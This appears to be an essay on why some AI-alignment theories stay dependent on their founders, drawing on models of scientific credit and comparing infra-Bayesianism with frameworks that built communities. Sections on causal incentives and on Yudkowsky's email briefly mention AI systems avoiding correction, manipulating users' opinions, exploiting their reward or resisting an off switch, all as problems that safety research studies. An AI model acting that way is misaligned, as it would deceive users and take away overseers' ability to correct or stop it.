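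This defence depends on the first few people making the most difference. In another version of the model, a method makes little progress until it has a critical mass of workers. Kitcher gives the chance of success as p(3x² − 2x³), where x is the number of workers divided by the number the method needs. If each method needs ten people, putting all ten on the better method gives a 50% chance, while splitting them six and four gives 43%.

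The difference is much larger with many frameworks. Suppose ten researchers could either each found a framework or all work on the same one, and each framework would have an 8% chance of success with unlimited workers. The other numbers are the same as before.

| Arrangement | Chance if the first workers matter most | Chance if each framework needs ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people on ten frameworks | 21% | 2% |
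| Ten people on one framework | 8% | 8% |

The column that agent foundations is closer to may depend on the task. Kosoy and Appel invented infra-Bayesianism quickly and by themselves, which suggests that a few people are enough to produce a new theory. Checking the proofs, writing an introduction and connecting the theory to reinforcement learning have taken much longer and would probably benefit from more people. Separate lines of research may therefore suit the early stages of a theory better than the later ones.

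The way credit is divided could prevent a framework from ever reaching critical mass. In the right-hand column, a founder working alone has about a 0.22% chance of success, and two people on one framework have about 0.83%. If they share the credit equally, each has a 0.42% chance of the prize, so a newcomer does almost twice as well by joining as by working alone. But if the newcomer would get only a quarter of the credit, their chance falls to 0.21%, and founding a separate framework is slightly better. Kitcher assumed equal chances of the prize, which is less realistic when everyone associates a theory with the person who named it.

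He also noticed that a large community can get stuck on one method because one person who switches can't make the alternative work alone. His solution was to have laboratory directors who can move a whole group to a new method. The founders of agency theories have no such groups, but a funder could hire several people at once to work on the same framework, so that none of them has to be the first to join.

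Kitcher's model also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer when someone finds one, so the losing groups know when to stop and join the winners. That assumption fits chemistry better than agent foundations, where Kosoy and Wentworth don't even agree on whether expected utility is a problem. Without a shared test of success, ten separate lines of research could continue indefinitely, and the field might never benefit from having tried them all. The case for many lines also favours finding a successor for each, since the field loses some of its variety whenever a founder stops without one.

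### When a dominant scientist dies

A founder might also keep others out unintentionally, as Thurston believed he had done in the study of foliations. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this idea on a much larger scale by examining what happened to areas of biomedical research after a leading scientist died.

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examines 452 scientists, from a pool of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their average age at death was 61. To find each scientist's subfields, the study used papers from the last five years of the scientist's life that listed them as last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. For each paper, an algorithm found articles on similar topics from their keywords, titles and abstracts. Because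 the algorithm ignores citations and co-authorship, it can include people who worked on the same questions without ever knowing the scientist who died.

Ira Herskowitz, for example, was a biologist in San Francisco who died in 2003. The algorithm found 72 articles related to one of his papers, on how yeast forms spores. Azoulay and colleagues matched subfields like this one with subfields of stars who were still alive. They chose source papers from the same journal and year that had similar numbers of authors and citations, and whose stars were of similar age. One match for Herskowitz's paper was a study of hepatitis C by Alan Perelson.

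This gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 that had not. They compared the change in publications after each death with the change in the matched subfields over the same years. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as the growth of science or topics going out of fashion. They excluded the star's own papers so that the count would not fall just because the star had stopped writing.

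After a star's death, publications by their former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the matched subfields, while publications by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the articles, so the rise outweighed the fall. Both changes were clear, but the overall increase of about 5% was too uncertain for a firm conclusion.

Most of the additional articles came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. These scientists addressed its main questions but drew more on ideas from outside it. Many of the articles were also important. The number of articles by outsiders that later ranked in the top 1% of biomedical papers by citations rose by about 38%.

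Azoulay and colleagues think this happened because outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous leader. Deliberate obstruction doesn't explain it, because only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on the panels that judge federal grant applications, and only three had edited a journal. The rise was about 13% for stars with more citations than the median and 4% for stars with fewer. It also tended to be smaller where the remaining researchers formed a close group or where the star's collaborators helped award grants, though these comparisons show only correlations.

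The American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019) concluded from the study that leading scientists may "overstay their welcome". But the outsiders seldom overturned what the star had established, and mostly added new ideas alongside the old ones. A living star might achieve much of the same effect by inviting newcomers in and leaving them good problems, as Thurston did when he turned to three-dimensional spaces.

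Kosoy and Wentworth probably don't keep people out in this way. Most potential contributors to infra-Bayesianism seem either not to know about it or to find it too hard. Wentworth left technical details for mathematicians to work out, but none came to do it. Some people may be intimidated, but there is no sign that many capable researchers are waiting for either founder to leave.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with very different structures, such as pure mathematics, where research teams are extremely small. American medical schools employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so when a star scientist died, thousands of people in nearby fields already had salaries, laboratories and most of the necessary knowledge. Agent foundations has no comparable pool of researchers, and most of the few it has are working on their own frameworks.

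The same percentages would also have very different consequences in a small group. In a framework with 100 papers, the founder might have written 50, close collaborators 40 and outsiders 10. If the founder died and the other two groups changed as they did in the life sciences, collaborators would write about 32 papers over a comparable later period and outsiders about 11. Total output would fall by more than half, even though outsiders would be writing more.

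## The possibility that the theories have not earned wider use

The theories may not deserve more researchers than they have, in which case better textbooks, clearer problems and longer grants aren't worth paying for. Capable people may have looked at the theories, judged correctly that they weren't worth years of study, and moved on. A sceptic could argue that few of their results matter to people who don't work on them, that nobody can check them against current AI systems, or that they will be ready too late to help.

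### Internal and external results

*A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* (2023) is David Matolcsi's response to John Wentworth's public request for an explanation of the theory. The paper separates internal results, which concern a theory's own objects, from external results, which answer questions people had before the theory existed. Cauchy's integral formula is an internal result of complex analysis, but mathematicians study the field so widely because it also produced external results, helping them calculate the area under the bell curve and prove the prime number theorem.

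Matolcsi thought infra-Bayesianism had many internal results, which he considered a necessary first step, but fewer external ones than people believed. A group of young researchers had even asked him whether they could already use it to combine competing scientific theories in a single model. He did count its treatment of Newcomb's problem as external, since anyone might ask how an agent could learn to take only one box.

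One reply was that whether a result counts as internal depends on the original question. If the goal is a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, then a theorem about simple infra-Bayesian learners is a step towards it. A strong enough performance guarantee could even be evidence that an algorithm was close to human-level AI, and nobody would call that internal. This is reasonable, but outsiders have to accept the founder's goal before they count the results, and those who doubt that safe AI needs a theory of agents will count very few.

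### What the guarantees cover

Matolcsi compared classical and infra-Bayesian learning theory in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023). Both theories measure an agent's performance by its regret, or how much worse it does than the best policy for its situation. A class of hypotheses is learnable if a single learning method's regret approaches zero under every hypothesis in the class as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

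The simplest classical theorem is about bandits, environments where each outcome depends only on the action just taken. Every class of bandits is learnable. An agent can learn by mostly repeating the action with the lowest average loss so far and trying the others less and less often. The infra-Bayesian counterpart is that every class of infra-bandits is learnable. In an infra-bandit, each action fixes only a credal set of probability distributions, and an adversary called Murphy picks one of them. The same strategy works, with almost the same proof. This is an internal result, because it answers a question nobody had before infra-Bayesianism existed.

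Matolcsi then asked what such theorems guarantee when the true environment is not among the hypotheses. Suppose an agent considers only bandits and can take either an action that loses reward or one that doesn't. Its policy is to take the losing action as long as its observations strictly alternate between two values, then switch to the other action forever. No bandit is likely to produce a long alternating sequence, so this policy has low regret in all of them. The classical guarantee therefore allows the policy, even though the agent would keep losing reward for no benefit in an environment that always alternates.

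Adding hypotheses solves some cases but leaves others. An agent that considers every environment with finitely many hidden states and no irreversible moves can handle alternation. But it may still fail when a bad observation comes at every square-free position, one not divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1.

Infra-Bayesianism does better here. Its agent can consider a partial law in which observations at multiples of 4 or 9 are always good and Murphy chooses the rest. Murphy could then make two thirds of all observations bad. If he produced the square-free sequence instead, only about 61% would be bad, but he would trick the agent into the costly action every time. In Matolcsi's example, the square-free sequence leaves the agent worse off, so an agent with low regret under this law cannot have the weakness.

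The low-regret guarantee is less useful when things go unexpectedly well. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. None of its laws explain why Murphy, who wants it to suffer, would permit so much good luck. The worst case hardly depends on what the agent does in such a situation, so the agent can touch the stove and still have low regret.

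An obvious repair is a law that limits how bad the rest of the world can be on average, but someone has to choose the period to average over. If the period is fixed, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will break the law. If it is the agent's whole life, the agent may have to spend much of that life testing the law.

A commenter objected that an agent has to explore, and that a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis favoured it. The commenter also proposed a stricter standard that would rule out the behaviour, but withdrew it because two true laws can call for different policies.

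Classical theory can also do more than it first appeared to. Matolcsi pointed to a 2011 proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that Solomonoff induction, the prediction rule behind AIXI, eventually learns that every other bit in a data stream is 0, even if the rest are unpredictable. He still thought such a simple fact shouldn't require a hard theorem. He judged the general infra-Bayesian guarantees "pretty weak" but better than the classical ones.

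### Regret bounds since 2023

Later theorems cover how quickly an agent learns, as well as whether it learns. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema. Their total number of trips is steady on average, but the split between the two changes unpredictably and may even depend on the lights. Ordinary bandit methods need either stable probabilities or a regular relation between the settings and the reward, and this example has neither.

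Kosoy's algorithm keeps total regret over N days to roughly √N, so the average daily shortfall shrinks towards zero about as fast as in an ordinary bandit problem. To get this result, she uses a weaker definition of regret, which compares the algorithm with the best result the city could guarantee against the least favourable drivers rather than with the best fixed setting in hindsight. Traffic engineers had not asked for the theorem, and Kosoy calls this version of the example "extremely simplistic".

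Alexander Appel and Kosoy later proved something closer to an external result. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), they considered an agent that plays T episodes in an environment where an adversary partly controls what happens after each action. Researchers in multi-agent learning had already studied this problem, and their best guarantee let regret grow as T^(2/3). Appel and Kosoy reduced this to √T. For a million episodes, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring other factors.

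However, the new bound grows much faster with the number of states S. If both bounds use the same scale for rewards, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the new one is lower only when the number of episodes T is greater than S⁷A, where A is the number of actions. With ten states and two actions, that means more than 20 million episodes. The algorithm is also too slow to be practical, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast one could achieve √T.

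*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner that may give several answers at once. Its prediction counts as correct if at least one answer is right and the true hypothesis allows all of them. Kosoy proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the best possible number of mistakes over N rounds either stays bounded, grows as √N or grows as N. The classification is neat, but it solves a problem that she had just defined. It will matter outside her own research if people who work on the uses she suggests, such as recommendation systems and data compression, find that they need it.

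The first objection is weaker now than it was in 2023, because infra-Bayesian researchers have improved at least one bound that other people cared about, though the bound still applies only to very small worlds.

### Theory without experiments

A theory can answer well-known mathematical questions and still be wrong about AI. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, wrote that it was hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to the work. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and Altair believes the field lacks understanding more than data. Altair compares the work to the theory of computation. People need some experience of the world to think of a computing machine, but they can then work out much of the theory without experiments.

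A critic outside AI safety, who wrote the longest reply, argued that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, there are a great many similar ones that don't, and only observation can tell them apart. People remember the abstract mathematics that later became useful and forget the rest. Computation may also be unusually easy to formalise, so a theorist can't assume that agency will be as easy.

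The critic also disputed that there is nothing to experiment on. Humans and current AI models both behave like agents in some ways and not in others, and the models are easy to test. A theory that explains nothing about either is unlikely to apply to the first powerful AI systems, which Nate Soares himself has predicted will be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess". Wentworth had accused most alignment researchers of searching under the streetlight, and the critic was half tempted to accuse the theorists of the same, because their toy models leave out the difficult details.

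The user aysja defended Altair with examples of concepts that came from thought rather than experiment, including Galileo's instantaneous velocity, Einstein's account of simultaneity and Turing's machines. Most experiments don't produce anything useful either, and a method that rarely succeeds can still be worthwhile if its successes are valuable enough. The critic answered that scientists later tested and corrected such ideas. Testing gives researchers a chance to discover that an idea is wrong, and without it a theorist can keep proving correct theorems about the wrong thing.

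Altair's comparison also leaves out one reason to trust the theory of computation. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined computability in very different ways, and the definitions turned out to be equivalent. Even without an experiment, this was good evidence that they had found the right concept. The theories of agency have not converged like this.

Infra-Bayesianism now has some simple experiments. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) implemented the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. The 15 researchers worked through SPAR, a mentoring programme, and did not include Kosoy or Appel.

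In the main learning experiment by Aryal and colleagues, an agent chooses between two arms, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and one that does so with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The researchers compared their agent, which plans for the worse kind of world, with a Bayesian agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward.

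| True share of risky worlds | Bayesian agent's estimate | Bayesian agent's median regret | Infra-Bayesian agent's median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than the Bayesian one when the Bayesian agent has a terrible estimate, but far worse when the world is usually safe. The result in the second row also depends on how extreme the estimate is. The reported losses imply that pulling the dangerous arm in a risky world leads to an average loss of 9.6, while avoiding it in a safe world leads to a loss of 0.4. So a Bayesian agent that knows which arm is which will avoid the dangerous one if it gives the risky world more than a 4% chance.

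Another test has a similar limitation. The agent chooses between two arms, the first paying out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with one between 0.4 and 0.8. An adversary may change both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a payout, but Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would do the same. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent correctly takes one box whenever the predictor is more than 55% accurate, but it is given the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn.

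These experiments show that the mathematics can run on a computer and behaves as intended, but they don't test whether real AI systems resemble infra-Bayesian agents, which is what the critic wanted to know.

### The 2016 reviews of MIRI's papers

MIRI had faced both objections almost a decade earlier. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked four of its own advisers and eight outside experts to assess recent MIRI papers as part of a grant decision. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains high praise and harsh criticism.

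In the best-received paper, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a form of reflection in a standard proof language. Reflection allows a system that proves theorems to trust another system much like itself, which a program might need to do to approve a new version of its own code. The outside reviewer called the paper "exceptionally well-written" and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But both internal reviewers doubted that practical AI systems would ever face the problem, because they expected those systems to rely on heuristics rather than proofs.

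Reviewers liked the other two papers less. *Inductive Coherence* describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it runs. One outside reviewer didn't find the results "particularly interesting". The algorithm was extremely slow, and there was probably no general way to tell how far an early estimate was from its final value.

The last paper dealt with predictions whose correct answers arrive after longer and longer delays, such as predictions about increasingly long computations. If the delay grows exponentially, only about log T answers have arrived after T steps, too few to tell which forecaster to trust. MIRI's researchers therefore proved a weaker guarantee under strong assumptions. One reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". Another found gaps in the proofs and complained that the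 notation was unclear when a standard framework already existed.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with almost all of the "day or two" review and conceded that the notation was more unusual than necessary, since "we aren't natives to this subfield". His colleague Jessica Taylor filled in the missing steps of the proofs. But Soares defended the choice of problems, arguing that if a heuristic approximates a method that doesn't work, the heuristic probably won't work either. He added that MIRI deliberately chose questions poorly suited to academia because other people were less likely to work on them.

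Soares said that neither of the weaker papers was very compelling by itself. One showed how to respect logical relations between statements, and the other showed how to learn from patterns in them. The simplest ways of doing these two things were incompatible, but attempts to combine them led to logical induction, a much stronger result that MIRI was about to publish.

Logical induction later contributed to a result in another framework. In their 2025 paper, Appel and Kosoy needed a way to predict an environment that an adversary partly controls. They built a prediction market in which each hypothesis is a bettor, and they cite Garrabrant and colleagues among their inspirations. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually have more money than the whole market holds, which is impossible,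 so the odds must become accurate. In the same way, a pessimistic bettor stops the market from overestimating rewards.

The reviewers were probably right about the papers they read. They could not have known that two minor results would lead to a better one, which is a weakness of judging a young theory paper by paper. But a funder can't assume that every minor result will lead to a better one.

### Too late to matter

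Someone can admire a theory and still decline to work on it because they expect powerful AI to arrive before the theory is ready. MIRI's leaders gave roughly this reason for closing their agent foundations team. The slow pace of infra-Bayesianism supports their reasoning. Its founders published the basic theory in 2020. A bound for bandit problems followed in 2024, and one for environments with changing states in 2025. The first working agent, in 2026, could handle only problems without changing states, such as two-armed bandits.

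Eliezer Yudkowsky had answered part of this objection before the 2016 reviews, in an email that Soares quoted. He expected most of the benefit to come from stating problems so clearly that people could see they were unsolved, rather than from finished methods. It is easy to say that an AI should have an off switch, but much harder to specify an AI that has no incentive to press the switch or to prevent others from pressing it. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for this failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as progress because later researchers would know not to ignore the problem.

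A warning like that can be useful within months, so the objection that the work will come too late is weaker against stating a problem clearly than against developing a complete theory. AI provers may also shorten the wait for theorems.

A shortage of time for this research also explains recent departures better than it explains the early lack of interest. Logical induction came out in 2016, when MIRI still thought there was time for such work, and few outsiders built on it even then.

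### Separating poor merit from poor communication

If few people use a theory, either it isn't very good or people haven't understood what is good about it, and these two explanations predict different things.

| Evidence | If the theory has little merit | If the problem is communication |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who finish learning it | Most leave unimpressed | Most go on to use it |
| Independent rediscovery | Other fields have no use for similar ideas | Other researchers reach the same ideas under other names |
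| Translation into standard terms | Little of interest remains | Specialists begin to use the results |

The readers who finished learning infra-Bayesianism are divided about it. Matolcsi understood it well and had serious doubts. Brittany Gelb and Marcus Ogren kept working on it, and Aryal's team learned enough to build an agent. But most people who finish learning a difficult theory liked it to begin with, and those who give up on it afterwards seldom write about it, so this record is probably too favourable.

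The 2016 reviewers are better evidence because Open Philanthropy asked them to read the papers, whether or not the subject interested them. Some praised the writing and still thought the research unlikely to help with safety, so poor communication can't explain their verdicts. Similarly, Lawrence Chan and his co-authors understood natural abstractions well enough to supply missing proofs but remained unconvinced by several of the theory's main claims.

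Researchers have found the basic ideas of infra-Bayesianism more than once, which counts in their favour. Economists had an equivalent update rule in 1993. More recently, *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) used another group's algorithm to handle hypotheses that allow several answers to each question. That group called the problem "online mistake-unaware learning for contextual bandits", and the paper calls it "multivalued online learning". *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies a related problem and proves bounds for learners that receive different amounts of feedback. Hypotheses that leave some things open are evidently useful to people with different aims.

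Specialists who can rediscover an idea from within their own field also have less need to learn infra-Bayesianism. None of these groups needed its more distinctive parts, such as infra-Bayesian physicalism. Similarly, researchers who proposed that different AI models converge on a shared representation of the world were asking much the same question as Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, but this doesn't show that natural latents are the right answer.

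Kosoy's thesis and her 2025 paper with Appel use credal sets and standard measures of regret, and their main results don't require a-measures. The central idea is therefore still useful when expressed in standard terms, which counts against the view that infra-Bayesianism is only an elaborate notation. But the theorems with the clearest value to outsiders use the part of the theory closest to what other fields already had, and the more original parts still have few results that outsiders would want.

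Wentworth and Lorell stated their theorems in standard terms from the start, so a lack of translation can't explain why few outsiders built on them before 2026.

Appel and Kosoy's open question about a fast algorithm is now a fair test of the merit explanation. A specialist in reinforcement learning can understand the question without reading the 2020 sequence, and an answer would be publishable. If specialists know about the question and still ignore it, difficult writing won't be a good explanation of why they ignore it.

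## Alignment frameworks that did gain a community

Singular learning theory, causal incentives, assistance games and mechanistic interpretability have all spread well beyond their founders, and each has researchers who could carry on without the founder. Their communities range from about a dozen regular collaborators to a few hundred people. Comparing these frameworks with infra-Bayesianism and natural abstractions lets us check the proposed causes of founder dependence against successes as well as failures.

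### Singular learning theory

In a neural network, many different settings of the weights can compute exactly the same function. Singular learning theory is the mathematics of models with this property, which classical statistics mostly assumes models don't have. Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, developed the theory with his students and collaborators over about 20 years, according to Daniel Murfet in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). Watanabe published a textbook on it in 2009. AI researchers took little notice, probably because the theory relies on highly technical algebraic geometry, according to *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*.

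The theory's main quantity measures how complex a trained network really is. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it so that researchers could estimate it for a particular network. The trained weights are at a minimum of the loss (the network's error), and around them is a region of weights whose loss is almost as low. The local learning coefficient describes how fast this region shrinks as the allowed extra loss decreases.

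Suppose a network has only two weights, w₁ and w₂. If its loss is w₁² + w₂², the region's area is proportional to the limit, and the coefficient is 1. If its loss is w₁²w₂⁴, the area is roughly proportional to the fourth root of the limit, and the coefficient is 1/4. Making the limit 16 times stricter cuts the first area to a sixteenth but the second only to about half. A low coefficient means that many nearby settings work almost equally well, so the network is simpler in the sense that it takes less information to specify a good setting.

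To estimate the coefficient, a researcher adds random noise to the trained weights, keeps them close to their trained values, and measures how much the loss rises on average. Lau and colleagues checked this method on simplified networks with up to 100 million parameters, whose exact coefficients they knew. They also found that common training choices, such as a higher learning rate, lowered the coefficient of an image classifier. With this method, a newcomer could now estimate the coefficient of almost any small network.

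Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had begun studying the theory with his group around 2020. His student Liam Carroll wrote a master's thesis on it in 2021, then used a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to turn the thesis into a series of posts. The posts require only basic Bayesian statistics and calculus. Even so, the amount of machinery puzzled one reader, who thought a simpler argument would give the same results, an objection similar to complaints about infra-Bayesianism. Carroll prepared the posts for a two-week summit in June 2023, which opened with a week of live-streamed tutorials, according to Lin (2023).

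Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies the theory to alignment, started in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. Within four months it had released software with introductory notebooks, published a list of open problems, given talks at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, and held a week-long conference in Oxford. Jesse Hoogland, one of its founders, described such events in AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024) as part of a strategy for reaching other researchers. By early 2025, Timaeus had eight people and about $2.5 million for the year, and it had estimated the coefficient for models with billions of parameters.

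People outside Melbourne and Timaeus now prove results of their own. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026), by researchers in Pisa, London, Oxford and Dresden, studies why some networks memorise their training data and only much later learn the general rule. When two sets of weights fit the data equally well, the theory favours the one with the lower coefficient. The paper reports that changes in the coefficient during training tracked when the network began to generalise.

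They also derived a formula for a simple type of network in which each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs, then multiplies the result by some output weights. Doubling a unit's input weights and dividing its output weights by four doesn't change the network's output, so each unit has one redundant parameter. The learning coefficient is usually half the number of parameters left after subtracting one per unit. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, found a formula of the same form for a broader class of networks, though only at certain points.

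Cullen and colleagues believed that nobody had found an exact formula for a non-linear network before. But *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), which appeared the same month, credits Miki Aoyagi with one for a very common type. The oversight at least suggests that several groups are working separately. Outsiders also teach the theory. Sergio Estan-Ruiz, a doctoral student at Imperial College London, offers a project for newcomers that begins with the theory and then applies it to the safety of language models (*Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment*).

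### Causal incentives

Tom Everitt, a researcher at Google DeepMind, started from diagrams that many computer scientists could already read. In Judea Pearl's causal graphs, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Influence diagrams add an agent's decisions and goals to such a graph. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and his co-authors explained that they wanted a formal theory of incentives because an AI system might have reasons to avoid correction or manipulate its users.

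*Agent Incentives*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, gives a test for whether an agent could gain by influencing something as a means to its goal. The diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through that thing, to the goal. Suppose a system recommends news stories and its goal is clicks. The stories affect the reader's opinions, and the opinions affect what the reader clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change opinions. If designers instead reward it for the clicks predicted from the reader's original opinions, the incentive disappears because the path no longer exists.

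*MONA* (2025) uses the same test to analyse a training method that stops an agent from planning several steps ahead to exploit its reward. An ordinary agent's action affects the next state of the world, which affects later states and rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. The diagram for MONA lacks the paths to later states and rewards. Given the diagrams, the proof takes only a few lines.

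Doctoral students helped build the framework from the beginning. Ryan Carey co-founded the Causal Incentives Working Group while a student at Oxford, according to LCFI's *Ryan Carey*. By 2023 the group had 13 members at seven institutions, according to an opening slide in *UAI 2023 tutorial* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023). Its software, *PyCID*, extends an existing library for graphical models, and the group's reading list includes Pearl's books for beginners.

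The group also publishes where academics get credit for it. As of April 2025, the Causal Incentives Working Group listed 20 papers, mostly from conferences and journals such as AAAI, NeurIPS and *Artificial Intelligence*. Referees had therefore checked much of the work for errors, which doesn't happen with forum posts. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, once collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding such venues, including that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

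Everitt is an author of 18 of the 20 causal incentives papers, but someone else is first author of 16, and those 16 have 11 different first authors. His name on a paper probably often means that he advised or collaborated with a person who could have led the next one alone. Causal incentives therefore probably depends on its founder less than the share of papers written without a founder suggests. That share is 10%, compared with 50% for infra-Bayesianism's short list in 2025, and the list of 20 leaves out papers by people who never joined the group.

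Some of those people have started to use the diagrams. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), which the South Korean government funded, applies them to agents built on language models. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the framework for use in economics. In one example, a consumer decides how much to spend this year and how much to save. The savings link the two years, so a modeller can solve next year's problem first and use the answer to choose this year's spending. The extended framework lets modellers build a large economy from such pieces. Sebastian Benthall belongs to the working group, so the paper was written without the founder but is not fully independent.

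A citation is weaker evidence that a framework has gained a community. For example, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) cites Everitt's diagrams as the standard way to describe an agent's existing incentives, then proposes a different method for giving agents new ones.

### Assistance games

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, founded a centre for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The centre's best-known theoretical idea is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. The machine has to work out the goal from what the person does and says.

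Suppose a robot assigns a 60% probability to its user wanting coffee and 40% to the user wanting tea. The right drink is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing, so making coffee immediately is worth 6 points on average. If asking loses the robot 1 point and always gets a true answer, asking first is worth 9 points, so the robot asks. A robot whose fixed goal is to make coffee would have no reason to ask, or to let anyone stop it.

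The mathematics comes from game theory and reinforcement learning, which computer science students at Berkeley could learn in ordinary courses. The centre did the most to bring in other people, because it could take on doctoral students. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed assistance games with Russell as a student, now has his own research group at MIT. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the original paper, runs the InterACT Lab at Berkeley, which received $775,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*.

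Assistance games would therefore survive Russell's retirement, but they don't seem to be growing quickly. Arb Research's Shallow Review website lists only five papers on the subject for 2025, one fewer than for Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. It lists six researchers, including Russell, and has no estimate of total staff. The real number of papers may be higher, since work on learning human preferences could easily be listed under another category.

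### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability includes reverse engineering trained networks. Chris Olah and his colleagues at Google and then OpenAI began with networks that classify images and found units in them that respond to curves and other simple features. Olah's team at Anthropic later extended this approach to language models.

Free software brought in many more people. TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda created, lets a user load a small language model and read or change its internal values. In activation patching, a popular first experiment, the user gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saves its internal values. The user then enters a similar sentence about the Colosseum, but replaces the values at one layer and word position with the saved ones. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that location carried the information about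 which landmark was meant. A beginner with some programming experience can do this in an afternoon on a rented graphics card.

Courses soon built on these tools. ARENA, a training programme in London, takes beginners through such experiments and received a grant of about $1 million in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. Outsiders now write tools too. *IRTK*, inspired by TransformerLens, has more than 170 modules for analysing language models, and a single developer created it by having Claude Opus write the first version.

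This is by far the largest of the four communities. Shallow Review lists 44 papers from 2025 on sparse coding, which splits a network's activity into separate concepts, and 33 on reverse engineering. It lists 14 on how structure forms during training, including Timaeus's work, and 10 on natural abstractions.

### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Inherited notation | Textbook or course | Experiment a newcomer can finish in weeks | Group funding | University posts | Papers without the founder |
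|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Yes, from geometry and statistics | Watanabe's textbook, 2009 | Yes, since 2023 | Yes, since 2023 | Yes | Yes, from several groups |
| Causal incentives | Yes, from Pearl | Pearl's books, a tutorial | Yes, on paper or in PyCID | Partly, through employers and universities | Yes | A few |
| Assistance games | Yes, from game theory | Part of general AI courses | Yes, in small simulations | Yes | Yes | Yes, but nobody has counted them |
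| Mechanistic interpretability | Mostly, from linear algebra | ARENA and others | Yes, in an afternoon | Yes | Yes, mostly later | Most of them |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Partly | Gelb's introduction, 2025 | Only simple ones, since 2026 | Small | No | Two of four in 2025 |
| Natural abstractions | Yes, from probability | No, but a full critical summary | Not an experiment, but checkable proofs since 2026 | Little | No | Few before 2026 |

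The last column describes a result rather than a cause, because a framework has a community only if people other than the founder publish on it. Of the other columns, university posts best distinguish the four frameworks with communities from the two founder-dependent theories, and a quick first experiment distinguishes them almost as well. Inherited notation is a poor predictor because natural abstractions, one of the founder-dependent theories, has it too.

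With only six cases, a neat pattern can appear by chance. If someone filled in each column at random with four yeses and two noes, each column would have a 1 in 15 chance of matching the real split, because there are 15 ways to place the noes. With five independent columns, the chance that at least one matches is about 29%. The real columns aren't independent, and several of the yeses were judgement calls, so the table is better for suggesting causes than for confirming them.

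### What came before growth

The history of singular learning theory makes it possible to put some of the causes in order:

1. Watanabe's notation and textbook came first, and for about a decade they brought in hardly anyone from AI.
2. Around 2020 Murfet, who had a permanent university post, began to study the theory with his students.
3. In the summer of 2023 came accessible explanations, a summit and a practical way to estimate the coefficient.
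4. Timaeus started that October, and its budget grew about seventeenfold by 2025.

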